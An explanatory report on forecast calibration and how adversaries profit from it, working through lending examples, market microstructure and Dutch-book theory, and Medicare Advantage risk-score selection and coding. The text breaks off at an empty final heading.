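# Exploiting miscalibrated model confidence: how adversaries profit from it and how far calibration protects decisions

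## Calibration, confidence and the decisions made from them

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated weather service gives a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Similarly, when a calibrated credit model gives loan applicants a 20% chance of default, about 20% of them default.

Calibration matters because people and programs act on a model's probabilities, often with nobody checking the individual case. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a US lending platform whose software approves and prices personal loans without human intervention. If the probabilities are systematically wrong, the decision-maker (the person, firm or program that acts on them) bears the loss, and someone else can gain from it. An adversary, in this setting, is anyone who knows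 something about the model's errors and profits by acting on it, whether or not they break a rule.

### What a stated probability means

A credit model takes a description of an applicant and returns an estimated probability of default. Nobody can compare that estimate with a real applicant's true probability, because lenders see only whether the applicant repays or defaults. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by simulating the cases. One of their memos describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing. Because they wrote the rules that generate the defaults, they know that companies fitting the memo default with probability 0.123.

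Calibration replaces the impossible comparison with one that anybody can make given enough records: gather all the cases that received the same forecast, and count. In the definition that Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it states,

P(the event happens | the stated probability is v) = v.

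A model is overconfident when it assigns its predicted outcome a probability higher than that outcome's actual frequency, and underconfident when the probability is lower. In machine learning, "confidence" usually means the probability that the model's own answer is correct, whereas credit models estimate the probability of one fixed event, default. Suppose a model assigns a 10% default probability to applicants of whom 20% default. It predicts repayment with 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so it is overconfident, but on a chart of default probabilities the same error appears as a number that is too low. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends checking the axis labels for this reason. For loans, "understated default risk" and "overstated default risk" are safer terms.

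### Reading a calibration table

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, give a small and rather extreme example of overconfidence. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI language model, to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then attempted them. After the team removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained, and the model settled nine of them.

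| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Solved | Observed frequency | Gap | Problems × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 20.0 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 10.8 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 9.3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 3.6 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.9 |

The model was overconfident in every band. An underconfident model would show the reverse, with observed frequencies above the stated ones.

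The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes such a table as the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each band weighted by its share of the cases. Here the last column sums to 44.6, and dividing by the 87 cases gives 0.513, so the model's probabilities were off by about 51 percentage points on average. They still helped distinguish solved from unsolved problems, since a randomly chosen solved problem had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

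The ECE has known faults as a summary. It depends on where the analyst draws the bands, and a band with a single problem in it, like the last row above, provides very little information. Gopalan and Hu show that the ECE can also jump when forecasts barely change. In their example, two kinds of case are equally common, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. A forecaster who states 50% for both has an ECE of zero. If the forecasts move to 49.9% for the first kind and 50.1% for the second, the ECE computed on exact forecast values rises to 0.499, because each kind of case now forms its own group. The ECE also drops the sign of the error, which a lender badly needs to know. Someone judging a system should therefore ask for the whole table.

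In lending, the errors often run towards caution. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compared the default probabilities that EU banks assigned to small and medium-sized companies with the default rates that followed. Weighted by exposure size, the stated probabilities were on average 1.5 times the observed rates. Some banks erred in the opposite direction. At the tenth percentile of banks, the ratio was about 0.5, meaning that defaults occurred at about twice the stated rate. One year's figures are weak evidence of miscalibration, because these probabilities are supposed to reflect a long-run average and banks add margins of conservatism to them. Even so, EU rules require banks to publish some comparisons of this kind, so outsiders can see part of the evidence.

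### From a probability to a decision

Consider a lender who earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, and who earns nothing by refusing. If an applicant defaults with probability p, approving the loan yields on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 3 = 1 − 4p.

This is positive when p is below 1/4, so the lender approves the loan below that probability and refuses it above. The decision threshold is the probability at which the decision-maker's best action changes, here 1/4. For a lender who earns g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default, the threshold is g / (g + l). The best response to a forecast is the action that would be best if the stated probability were true. The stake of an action is the difference in payoff between its two possible outcomes. Approval has a stake of 4, because its payoff is +1 if the loan is repaid and −3 if it defaults, and refusal has a stake of 0.

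Real lenders face more complicated payoffs. In the credit-scoring set-up of *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), the loss from a default grows with the customer's credit line, and the cost of turning away a good customer depends on what the lender earns by lending the money to someone else. The threshold therefore differs between applicants, but the reasoning behind it is the same.

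### Why it pays to trust a calibrated forecast

If the forecasts are calibrated, a lender should not lower the approval threshold from 25% to 20% just because the model does not know each applicant's true probability. Gopalan and Hu prove that, for any payoffs, a decision-maker who sees only a calibrated forecast cannot do better on average than to best respond to it. They also prove the converse, that if best responding is optimal for every possible set of payoffs, the forecasts must be calibrated.

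A rule that uses only the forecast must treat all applicants with the same forecast alike. It could choose between actions at random, but a mixture of two actions never beats the better of the two. Among the applicants given forecast v, a fraction v default, so each action earns on average exactly what it would earn if v were every applicant's true probability. The best response to v is therefore the best action for that group. Since this holds for every group, no rule that uses only the forecast can earn more in total than best-responding to it.

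For example, a lender might earn 1 unit on each repaid loan and lose 3 on each default. A calibrated model gives 600 of its 1,000 applicants a 10% probability of default and the other 400 a 30% probability. The lender approves the 600, of whom 540 repay and 60 default, for a profit of 540 − 180 = 360 units. Approving the other 400 as well would earn 280 and lose 360, which would reduce its profit by 80.

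The same argument also makes the lender's payoff predictable, which lenders may value as much as optimality. Simeone (2026) points out in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that the average payoff the lender computes from the forecasts is the average it receives. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that, under full calibration, the plain best response is still the best policy for a decision-maker who guards against the least favourable world consistent with the forecasts' calibration.

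When calibration fails, the lender can earn less than forecast and can also make the wrong decision. The average payoff per approved loan falls short of the forecast by the stake times the gap between the actual and stated default rates. If 20% of the 600 default where the model stated 10%, each loan earns 0.2 on average instead of the expected 0.6. Approving them was still right, because 20% is below the 25% threshold. Approval is the wrong decision only if the actual rate exceeds 25%.

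Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, illustrate the difference with a forecaster who states a 40% chance of rain when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The ECE is 0.2, but somebody who takes an umbrella at 50% or above loses nothing by trusting the forecasts, because each one is on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency. The ECE can therefore overstate the harm to decisions, but it does set an upper limit on that harm. For the lender, wrong decisions cost at most 4 times the ECE per applicant, if the ECE is computed on exact forecast values. An error that crosses the threshold costs 4 times the distance from the threshold to the true rate, and that distance is never more than the gap between the forecast and the true rate.

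### Calibration without accuracy

A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In the example, 60 + 120 = 180 of the 1,000 applicants would default if they all received loans, a base rate of 18%. A forecaster who states 18% for every applicant is perfectly calibrated. The lender then approves everybody and earns 820 − 540 = 280, the same as a lender who knew only the base rate. The guarantee still holds, because there is no better way to use these forecasts, but the lender earns 80 less than with the more discriminating model.

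Recalibrating a weak model can be little better than giving every case the same forecast. *CredWise* (2026) reports a credit model whose ECE fell from 0.286 to 0.059 after a standard correction. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (lower is better), fell from 0.216 to 0.127. Forecasting the test set's default rate, 15.75%, for every loan would have scored 0.133, which is about 94% of the same improvement. The correction did not change how the model ranked borrowers.

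Accurate models are also often poorly calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an older five-layer one but far more overconfident. Among the 15 language models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

### Two conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that the forecast is all the decision-maker knows. Suppose 500 of the 600 applicants at 10% are ordinary borrowers, of whom 6% default. The other 100 took out another loan last week, too recently for the credit file to show it, and 30% of them default. Each group produces 30 defaults, so the 10% forecast is calibrated for the 600 together but too high for the first group and too low for the second. A lender who could identify the recent borrowers would refuse them and earn 380 instead of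 360, but for a lender who cannot, approving all 600 is still the best policy.

The guarantee also assumes that the cases come from the population on which the model is calibrated, and an adversary attacks this assumption. Suppose a broker learns that the model doesn't detect loans taken out in the past week, and next month the 600 applicants with a forecast default risk of 10% are all recent borrowers. The model and its forecasts are unchanged, so the lender approves all 600. Of these, 180 default, and the lender loses 120 instead of making the forecast profit of 360.

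*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) shows that the default rate among approved applicants equals their average stated probability of default plus the average gap between the true and stated probabilities. With exact calibration, that gap is zero and the default rate cannot exceed the approval threshold. The broker raises the gap from zero to 20 percentage points solely by choosing which cases reach the model, while the stated probabilities stay at 10%. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups, is a defence against this kind of selection.

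Real loan portfolios contain groups of this kind, with or without a broker. On the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men returned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. The platform withheld its risk score, so the team trained a substitute on the same applicant data. The substitute was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it understated default risk for Black borrowers and somewhat overstated it for women. The platform's own prices are consistent with this, since Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers at any given interest rate. The team found no sign that the differences in profit arose because some groups shopped more shrewdly for loans. Adding race and gender to the substitute model removed the miscalibration, but US fair-lending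 law forbids lenders to use them.

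## Who can profit from a wrong probability, and how

The broker in the last example only had to know that the model misses loans taken out in the past week. The scheme took no technical skill, and every application was genuine. Other adversaries have different knowledge and different ways to use it, so a defence that stops one may not stop another. Before choosing a defence, a decision-maker should work out what the likely adversary knows, what they can do, and what resources they would need to do it.

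### Describing the adversary

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers by their goals, their capabilities and their knowledge of the machine-learning system. A "white-box" attacker has the training data, architecture and settings, while a "black-box" attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. The capabilities include tampering with the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs. The broker submits genuine cases that the model gets wrong, without tampering with any of these. The taxonomy does not list this as an attack, so a system could pass a security review based on the taxonomy and still lose money to its own applicants.

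This kind of adversary benefits more from knowing the cases than from knowing the model. An adversary who sees the scores, or infers them from past approvals, can tell which cases the decision-maker will accept. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) warns that publishing well-calibrated confidence scores may reveal patterns that help targeted attacks. Knowing the payoffs also helps, because the same error is worth ten times as much on a loan ten times as large.

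Features that the model lacks are even more valuable to an adversary. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied US subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006, which lenders sold to investors. The investors saw only some of each borrower's characteristics. As lenders sold more loans, they had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics, even if unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower. Over time, interest rates came to depend only on the reported characteristics. This pattern fits lenders choosing loans that the investors' models overrated, though on its own it could also mean that lenders had stopped paying attention to the unreported characteristics.

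At the extreme, the adversary knows the outcome itself, like an applicant who has no intention of repaying.

The adversary's costs determine whether they use any of this knowledge. As in the earlier example, suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. A broker earns a commission of 0.05 on each approved loan and spends 0.02 on finding the borrower. A borrower with a 35% risk of default then costs the lender 0.4 on average and earns the broker 0.03, so a small incentive can cause a much larger loss. Because the broker's gain is small, a modest penalty can remove it. Charging the broker 0.1 for each default would cost them 0.035 on average for this borrower, more than the profit, but only 0.005 for a borrower with a 5% risk.

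### Four routes to a profit

**Selecting cases.** The adversary chooses which cases reach the model, or which of the decision-maker's offers to accept, while the data are accurate and the model works as designed. Private insurers in US Medicare Advantage and people who sell homes to automated buyers can do this.

**Taking the other side of a price or bet.** *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2020) gives an example in which a forecaster tells a patient, Alice, that a medical product has a 50% chance of working for her. The forecaster backs this up by accepting an even bet. Alice pays $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average. If Alice already knows the product will fail, she can take the bet just to collect the $6.

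A bettor who can choose the bet can exploit more errors than a borrower can, because an error that does not change the lender's decision can still make a bet profitable. Gopalan and Hu's theorem implies that any miscalibration causes losses under some set of payoffs, and an adversary who chooses the terms can look for those payoffs.

An adversary who deals with the same system repeatedly can observe its behaviour and adjust. More accurate forecasts do not always protect against this. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) considers players who commit to a strategy, such as a patrol schedule, while others respond to it knowing the true state of the world. It constructs a game in which one prediction is more accurate than another by every measure, yet the player who uses it earns less. The example shows that this can happen but does not establish how often it does.

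An adversary can alter the input itself, for example by adding faint noise to an image. A calibration attack does this to change the model's confidence but not its answer. The security taxonomy covers this kind of tampering well. Checking that inputs are authentic may catch it, but would not stop a broker whose applications are all truthful.

### What selection costs

Consider a lender who earns g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default. The model states a default probability v for a group of applicants, and the lender approves them. The forecast promises an average payoff per loan of

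(1 − v) × g − v × l = g − (g + l) × v.

If the true default rate among the applicants who actually arrive is p, the lender receives g − (g + l) × p. Subtracting one from the other gives

shortfall per selected case = (g + l) × (p − v).

The first factor is the stake, and the second is the gap between the true and stated probabilities among the selected cases. The formula also gives the forecaster's loss in Alice's bet. The stake there is $12 (the difference between winning $6 and losing $6) and the gap is 40 percentage points, so the forecaster loses $4.80 on average. Zhao and Ermon use the formula in reverse and show that a bet with the right stake exactly compensates a decision-maker for a forecast's error.

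A model can assign a 20% default risk to each of 1,000 applicants when half of them default at a rate of 5% and the other half at 35%. The forecast is calibrated, because 25 + 175 = 200 applicants default. With the usual payoffs of +1 for a repaid loan and −3 for a default, the approval threshold is 25%, so the lender approves everybody. If all 1,000 apply, the lender earns 1 − 4 × 0.20 = 0.2 per loan, as the forecast implies. If only the riskier half apply, it earns 1 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.4 per loan. The shortfall of 0.6 is the difference between the two payoffs, 4, times the 0.15 gap between the actual and forecast default rates.

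A test on the original population would find the forecasts perfectly calibrated on average, both before and after the lender started losing money.

Even partial selection can make the lender lose money. If a share s of the applicants comes from the riskier half, the default rate is 0.05 + 0.30s and the lender earns 0.8 − 1.2s per loan. The lender breaks even when two-thirds of applicants are from the riskier half and loses 0.16 per loan when 80% are.

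How much an adversary can extract depends on what they know. The table shows the worst a broker could do with the same 1,000 applicants and the same model.

| What the broker knows | Applicants sent | Default rate | Lender's payoff per loan | Shortfall per loan | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the score | Any number | 20% on average | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Which half each applicant is in | 500 | 35% | −0.4 | 0.6 | 300 |
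| Who will default | 200 | 100% | −3 | 3.2 | 640 |

The last column shows the lender's exposure to each broker, which is the most that an adversary of that kind can make the lender lose relative to what the forecasts predicted. An exposure figure for a model is therefore meaningless without a description of the adversary.

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, describe the same failure as the loss of a guarantee. In their model of a bank, average calibration ensures that at most 25% of approvals go to unqualified customers, as long as customers come from the original population. Customers who can tell that the bank overrates them become more likely to apply, and the guarantee then no longer holds. In the worst case, the only applicants are people the bank approves by mistake, and it loses 3 on each of them.

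When stakes differ between loans, the lender has to multiply each loan's stake by its gap before averaging. Suppose half the loans have a stake of 2 and default 10 percentage points less often than stated, and the other half have a stake of 10 and default 10 points more often than stated. The average gap is zero, but the average shortfall is (−0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.4. An adversary who knows the payoffs will look for large loans with understated risk, and a calibration table that counts every loan equally can miss them.

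### Good applicants whom the lender refuses

A rival can also profit when the model overstates risk. If a group of applicants has a true default risk of 10% but the model scores them at 30%, the lender refuses them because 30% is above its threshold. A rival who knows their true risk can lend to them on the same terms and earn an average of 1 − 4 × 0.10 = 0.6 per loan.

The exposure formula gives a shortfall of zero here because refusal has a stake of zero. The lender expected to earn nothing from these applicants and earned nothing, but it missed out on the 0.6 per applicant that it could have made. This loss is harder to detect than bad loans because a lender does not observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find such errors, the lender needs outside evidence, such as repayment records from other lenders, or has to approve a few applicants above the threshold as a test.

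### Profiting from a calibrated forecast

A rival can also profit when a calibration table would show no error in the lender's forecasts. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a competing lender who can tell the two halves apart could offer slightly better terms to the safer 500 and earn almost 0.8 on each. The original lender would be left with the riskier 500 and lose 0.4 on each, even though its 20% forecast was calibrated for the 1,000 people it offered loans to. It needed to forecast the default rate among those who would accept.

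In a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica Hullman points out that calibrated predictions may not be enough for doctors and other experts who know things the model doesn't. An opponent can also know such things, and the lender's calibration does not limit what someone with a better forecast can do.

The rival's model does not need to be calibrated either. If its estimates for the two halves were 15% and 45% instead of the true 5% and 35%, the rival would still lend to the right people. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives an example in which a miscalibrated but more informative predictor serves decision-makers at least as well as a perfectly calibrated one, whatever their payoffs. A firm that compares itself with competitors only on calibration error could therefore conclude that its model is better while they take its best customers.

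Financial dealers have long treated this problem as a cost of doing business. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a dealer who posts one price for selling a share and another for buying it. Some customers know more than the dealer about the share's value, and others trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. One customer in five knows which, and the rest buy or sell at random. A dealer who trades at the calibrated price of 0.50 breaks even on average with the uninformed customers and loses 0.50 to each informed one. Because informed customers buy only when the share is worth 1, it is worth 1 in 60% of all purchases. The dealer therefore breaks even overall by selling at 0.60 and, by the same argument, buying at 0.40. Informed customers still gain 0.40 per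 trade, at the expense of the uninformed, who lose 0.10 per trade on average.

Glosten and Milgrom show that this defence fails when the informed customers are too numerous or know too much, relative to how willing the others are to trade at poor prices. No pair of prices then lets the dealer break even, and trading stops until the informed customers leave or their information gets out some other way. The lender is in a similar position when only the riskier half apply, because the best response to a 35% default rate is to refuse everybody.

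The more accurate party tends to win, even without inside information. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2020) consider two people who estimate the probability of an event and bet against each other at odds set by the midpoint of their estimates, betting more when they disagree more. They assume that neither person consistently overestimates or underestimates the probability. The first person's average gain is then proportional to the second's mean squared error minus the first's, so a small advantage in accuracy yields a small profit on average.

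They also study a bookmaker with no competitors, facing gamblers whose estimates are right on average. As the bookmaker's typical error grows from zero to a third of the distance between the gamblers' average estimate and their most extreme one, the best spread between its two prices doubles and its profit halves.

### When competition limits the harm

Economists object that if an error is profitable, several adversaries should compete to exploit it, and the competition should return most of the profit to the victim. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a result of this kind about Dutch books, which are series of trades that the victim willingly accepts one by one but that together leave the victim strictly poorer. The paper shows that in a competitive market nobody ends up in a Dutch book, even people with inconsistent preferences or false beliefs about their own future behaviour.

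*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes a consumer who starts with 3, 2 and 1 units to consume over three days and wrongly expects to be patient tomorrow. A single trader who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers can use two trades to leave the consumer with about 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 units, which is less on every day. When traders compete, their offers improve and the consumer ends up with 3, 2 and 1 again.

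The theorem concerns people who mispredict themselves. It applies only by analogy to someone with a wrong probability for an outside event, and the analogy works when that person trades at a price set by others. Suppose a contract pays 1 if an event happens, and the buyer believes the probability is 60% when it is really 35%. A lone seller who knows this can charge almost 0.60 and gain about 0.25 on average. If many sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price is close to 0.35, which is fair to the buyer despite the mistake.

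A lender who approves loans on its own model's probabilities is in the opposite position, because it sets the terms. If ten brokers discover the same blind spot in the model, they may compete by cutting their fees, but the savings go to the borrowers. The lender still receives applicants who default 35% of the time, and probably receives them sooner. Rivals competing for the good applicants it refused will lower those applicants' interest rates, which doesn't help the lender either. Competition can help someone who sets prices if they learn from the trades. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the dealer's estimate of the share's value tends to converge with the informed traders' estimate, but a credit model with fixed scores isn't updated in response to who applies.

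The protection is incomplete even for people who take market prices. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, assumes that trading is free. It finds that with transaction costs, Dutch books become plausible for people who mispredict their own behaviour. Competition can also be slow to lower markups. In one of Laibson's calculations, where buyers make normally distributed errors in valuing similar products, going from 10 sellers to a million reduces the markup by only about two-thirds.

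Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka show in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets* that customers can be harmed even when the firms exploiting them earn no profit. In their credit market, competition drives lenders' profits to zero, but borrowers who overestimate their self-control expect to repay early, so they borrow too much, then delay repayment and incur costs they did not foresee. They also find that banks can keep the profits from hidden fees despite competition. A bank could in principle return the fees it earns from naive customers through a generous sign-up offer, but the offer would also attract people who want only the sign-up money and know how to avoid the fees. If there are enough of them, no bank can afford to make the offer.

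## What selection against predictions has cost: health insurance payments and automated home buying

Two markets have produced enough data to show what selection against a prediction costs. The US government pays private health insurers according to a forecast of what each member will cost, and since 2014 several companies have bought homes at prices set by an algorithm. Calibration means much the same for these forecasts, which are amounts of money, as it does for probabilities. People with a predicted cost of $10,000 should cost $10,000 on average. The shortfall on each case is the gap between the predicted and the actual amount.

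### How Medicare pays private insurers

Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the plan's insurer a fixed sum per member, and the insurer bears the cost of the member's care. In 2025, 55% of eligible people (34.9 million) had chosen a private plan, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

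The payment is a base rate multiplied by a risk score. The base rate depends on the insurer's bid and on what traditional Medicare spends in the member's county. The risk score predicts the member's cost relative to the average person in traditional Medicare, so a score of 2 means twice the average. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates the score from the previous year's diagnoses and characteristics such as age and sex. In an example from MedPAC, an insurer would have received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, including $1,284 for the diabetes. If he had also been diagnosed with vascular disease, the insurer would have received another $3,620.

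CMS fits the formula to patients in traditional Medicare. If the people who joined private plans were a random sample of those with the same score, the payments would match what they would have cost in traditional Medicare. But if people who cost less than others with the same score are more likely to join, the government overpays. When a man with a predicted cost of $8,010 actually costs $6,000, his insurer gains $2,010 that the government would have saved if he had stayed in traditional Medicare.

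Insurers are not allowed to turn applicants away or charge sick people more for the same plan. But they can influence who joins and who stays through advertising, their choice of doctors and hospitals, and extra benefits such as gym memberships.

### What happened when the formula improved

Before 2004, the payment formula relied mainly on demographic characteristics, which explained about 1% of the variation in people's costs. Insurers enrolled members who cost much less than the formula predicted. In 2004, CMS began to phase in a formula that used 70 disease categories and explained 11% of the variation.

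In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues tested whether the new formula reduced overpayments. They used a survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to medical claims. Insurers did not report their members' costs, so the team measured people's costs in the year before they left traditional Medicare, when the government still paid their bills. The data contained about 1,500 such moves, and the team examined how the difference between people who left and people who stayed changed after 2003. They also calculated the scores the new formula would have given people in earlier years.

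Before the reform, people who moved to private plans had cost $2,847 a year less than those who stayed. After the reform, this difference was $173 larger, a statistically insignificant change. But the movers' risk scores rose by 0.106 relative to the stayers', closing about a third of the gap in scores between the two groups. One point of risk score corresponded to about $9,900 of annual cost, so the predicted cost of a mover rose by about $1,050 relative to a stayer, while the actual cost did not rise. For a given score, movers became about $1,200 cheaper than before, relative to stayers.

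The rise in scores is only marginally significant in the main analysis but clearer in analyses that exclude extreme scores or compare medians. Insurers' own recording of diagnoses cannot explain the rise, because the scores came from claims made before the person joined.

Selection fell on the factors in the formula and rose on those outside it. This is what one would expect if insurers stopped avoiding people with the diseases in the formula and enrolled the cheaper patients among them.

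A test on past data would have missed this problem. Among people who joined private plans before 2004, the new formula predicted costs about as well as it did for those who did not join. If the same kinds of people had kept joining, the formula would have removed most of the overpayment. Its errors became expensive only once payments depended on it and different people joined.

The formula grouped breast, prostate and colorectal cancer into one category, although treating breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less than treating prostate cancer. It therefore overpaid for most women in the category. After the reform, these women became more likely to join private plans, while the men did not. Brown and colleagues then split the ten largest disease categories by sex. After the reform, but not before it, people in the groups that the formula overpaid most were more likely to move to private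 plans. This is good evidence that enrolment followed the formula's errors, though it does not establish how insurers achieved this. Insurers had detailed claims data and could have aimed their advertising at profitable groups.

The effect on total overpayments is harder to estimate, because the government also raised payments to all private plans at about the same time. To separate the two effects, the team used death rates as a stand-in for costs. After allowing for the risk score in use at the time, members of private plans were less likely to die than other people, and this difference widened by 0.6 percentage points after the reform. The team converted this into $317 of extra overpayment per member per year, about 4% of average spending. With the general payment increases included, overpayments rose by $736 to $988.

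A second calculation in the paper supports the same conclusion but has large error bands. Overpayments rose by $1,500 to $2,000 for people who joined after 2003 and fell by $700 for the larger group who had joined earlier. The evidence that the reform failed to reduce overpayments is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased them.

Evidence from later years is mixed. Brown and colleagues cite one analysis that found about as much selection in 2007 and 2008 as before, and another that found less. By then, even without selection, the government was paying private plans 13% to 14% more than traditional Medicare would have cost, so an insurer could profit from an average member and had less reason to look for members who cost unusually little to cover.

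### Why a better prediction can cost more

This happens because costs vary more among people with high predicted costs. Nearly all healthy people cost little, but two people with the same serious diagnosis can have very different bills. Thomas Scully, who ran CMS from 2001 to 2003, described the insurer's perspective: "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000."

Brown and colleagues estimate how much an insurer could gain by selecting whom it covers. For a person with a risk score of 0.5, the overpayment cannot exceed about $3,500, because the payment is no larger than that and costs cannot be negative. An insurer that could avoid the costliest 10% of people with a score of 2 would gain over $5,000 on average on each of the rest, and at a score of 5 it would gain over $9,000. Under both the old and the new formula, about 77% of people cost less than predicted, because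 a few very expensive patients raise the average. An insurer can therefore gain just by avoiding some of the most expensive patients.

The paper also gives a small example with three equally common types of people: healthy people, who cost 5 to insure, and two types of cancer patients, who cost 6 and 13. Under the old formula, the insurer receives the overall average of 8 for everybody. Under the new one, it receives 5 for people without a diagnosis and 9.5, the average for cancer patients, for anyone with cancer. The insurer has to spend money to attract a particular type, and finding the cheaper cancer patients costs more than finding healthy people.

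| | No diagnosis | Cancer in remission | Cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting this type | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Old payment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Old overpayment | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| Insurer's old profit | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| New payment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| New overpayment | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Insurer's new profit | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Under the old formula, the insurer attracts healthy people and the government overpays by 3 for each. Under the new one, it attracts patients in remission and the government overpays by 3.5. Both formulas are calibrated for the whole population, and the new one is more accurate, with a mean squared error of 8.2 instead of 12.7. The government still loses more per member because the insurer can now find a group with a larger overpayment.

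The insurer also does worse, since its profit falls from 2 to 1.5. It now spends more on finding the right patients, so part of the government's extra payment is spent on that search and benefits neither side.

The result depends on how much costs vary within the cancer group. If the two types of cancer patient cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the payment is still 9.5, but the overpayment for a patient in remission is 2.5. This is less than the original 3, so the reform works. A finer formula can therefore raise or lower exposure, and its average accuracy is not enough to tell which.

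### What Medicare pays for selection now

MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay private plans $615 billion in 2026, $76 billion (14%) more than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Favourable selection, meaning that members would cost less in traditional Medicare than their risk scores predict, accounts for $57 billion. Another $22 billion comes from intensive coding, meaning that private plans record more diagnoses for a given patient than traditional Medicare would. Without these two effects, private plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

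Plans use much of the $76 billion to lower charges and add benefits such as dental care, which helps them attract members, so the figure does not measure insurers' profits. As with the competing brokers who cut their fees, competition can pass some of the gain to other people without returning it to those who pay for the error. People who stay in traditional Medicare are among those who pay, because MedPAC estimates that the higher payments add about $175 a year to everyone's premiums for doctors' services.

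Favourable selection need not be deliberate. People who are less inclined to see a doctor than others with the same illnesses may not mind a plan that restricts their choice of doctors or requires approval for treatment, while people who expect to need a lot of care may avoid such a plan. An insurer can gain from this difference without knowing about it, and the government loses the same amount either way. Looking for bad intent is therefore a poor way to check for a selection problem.

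MedPAC has found favourable selection among people with high risk scores as well as those with low ones, so insurers can enrol many sick people and still have members who cost less than predicted.

Coding works differently because the insurer affects the information that goes into the prediction. Some of the additional diagnoses are genuine conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare had no financial reason to record, while others are fraudulent. CMS compensates by reducing all private plans' risk scores by 5.9%, but in 2024, 16% of members were in plans that coded less intensively than the reduction allows for, while eight organisations coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare. The uniform reduction therefore penalises the first group and leaves the second with much of its gain.

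CMS tried to address the problem by changing the formula itself, phasing in a new version, V28, between 2024 and 2026. V28 drops or limits the diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. For example, it no longer pays more for diabetes with complications than for diabetes without them. MedPAC calculates that, before the 5.9% reduction, private plans' scores in 2024 would have been about 18% too high under the old version and 9% too high under V28.

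Here, the prediction became harder to exploit because it used less information. The severity of a patient's diabetes helps predict cost, but it is less useful to the formula if the insurer reports it and profits from reporting it as severe. The improvement may not last. MedPAC (2026) warned in a June presentation that coding may change as insurers adapt to the new version.

V28's effect on selection is still unknown. The selection estimate uses data only through 2023, the year before V28's phase-in began, and the $57 billion figure is a projection from those data.

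### The dispute over these estimates

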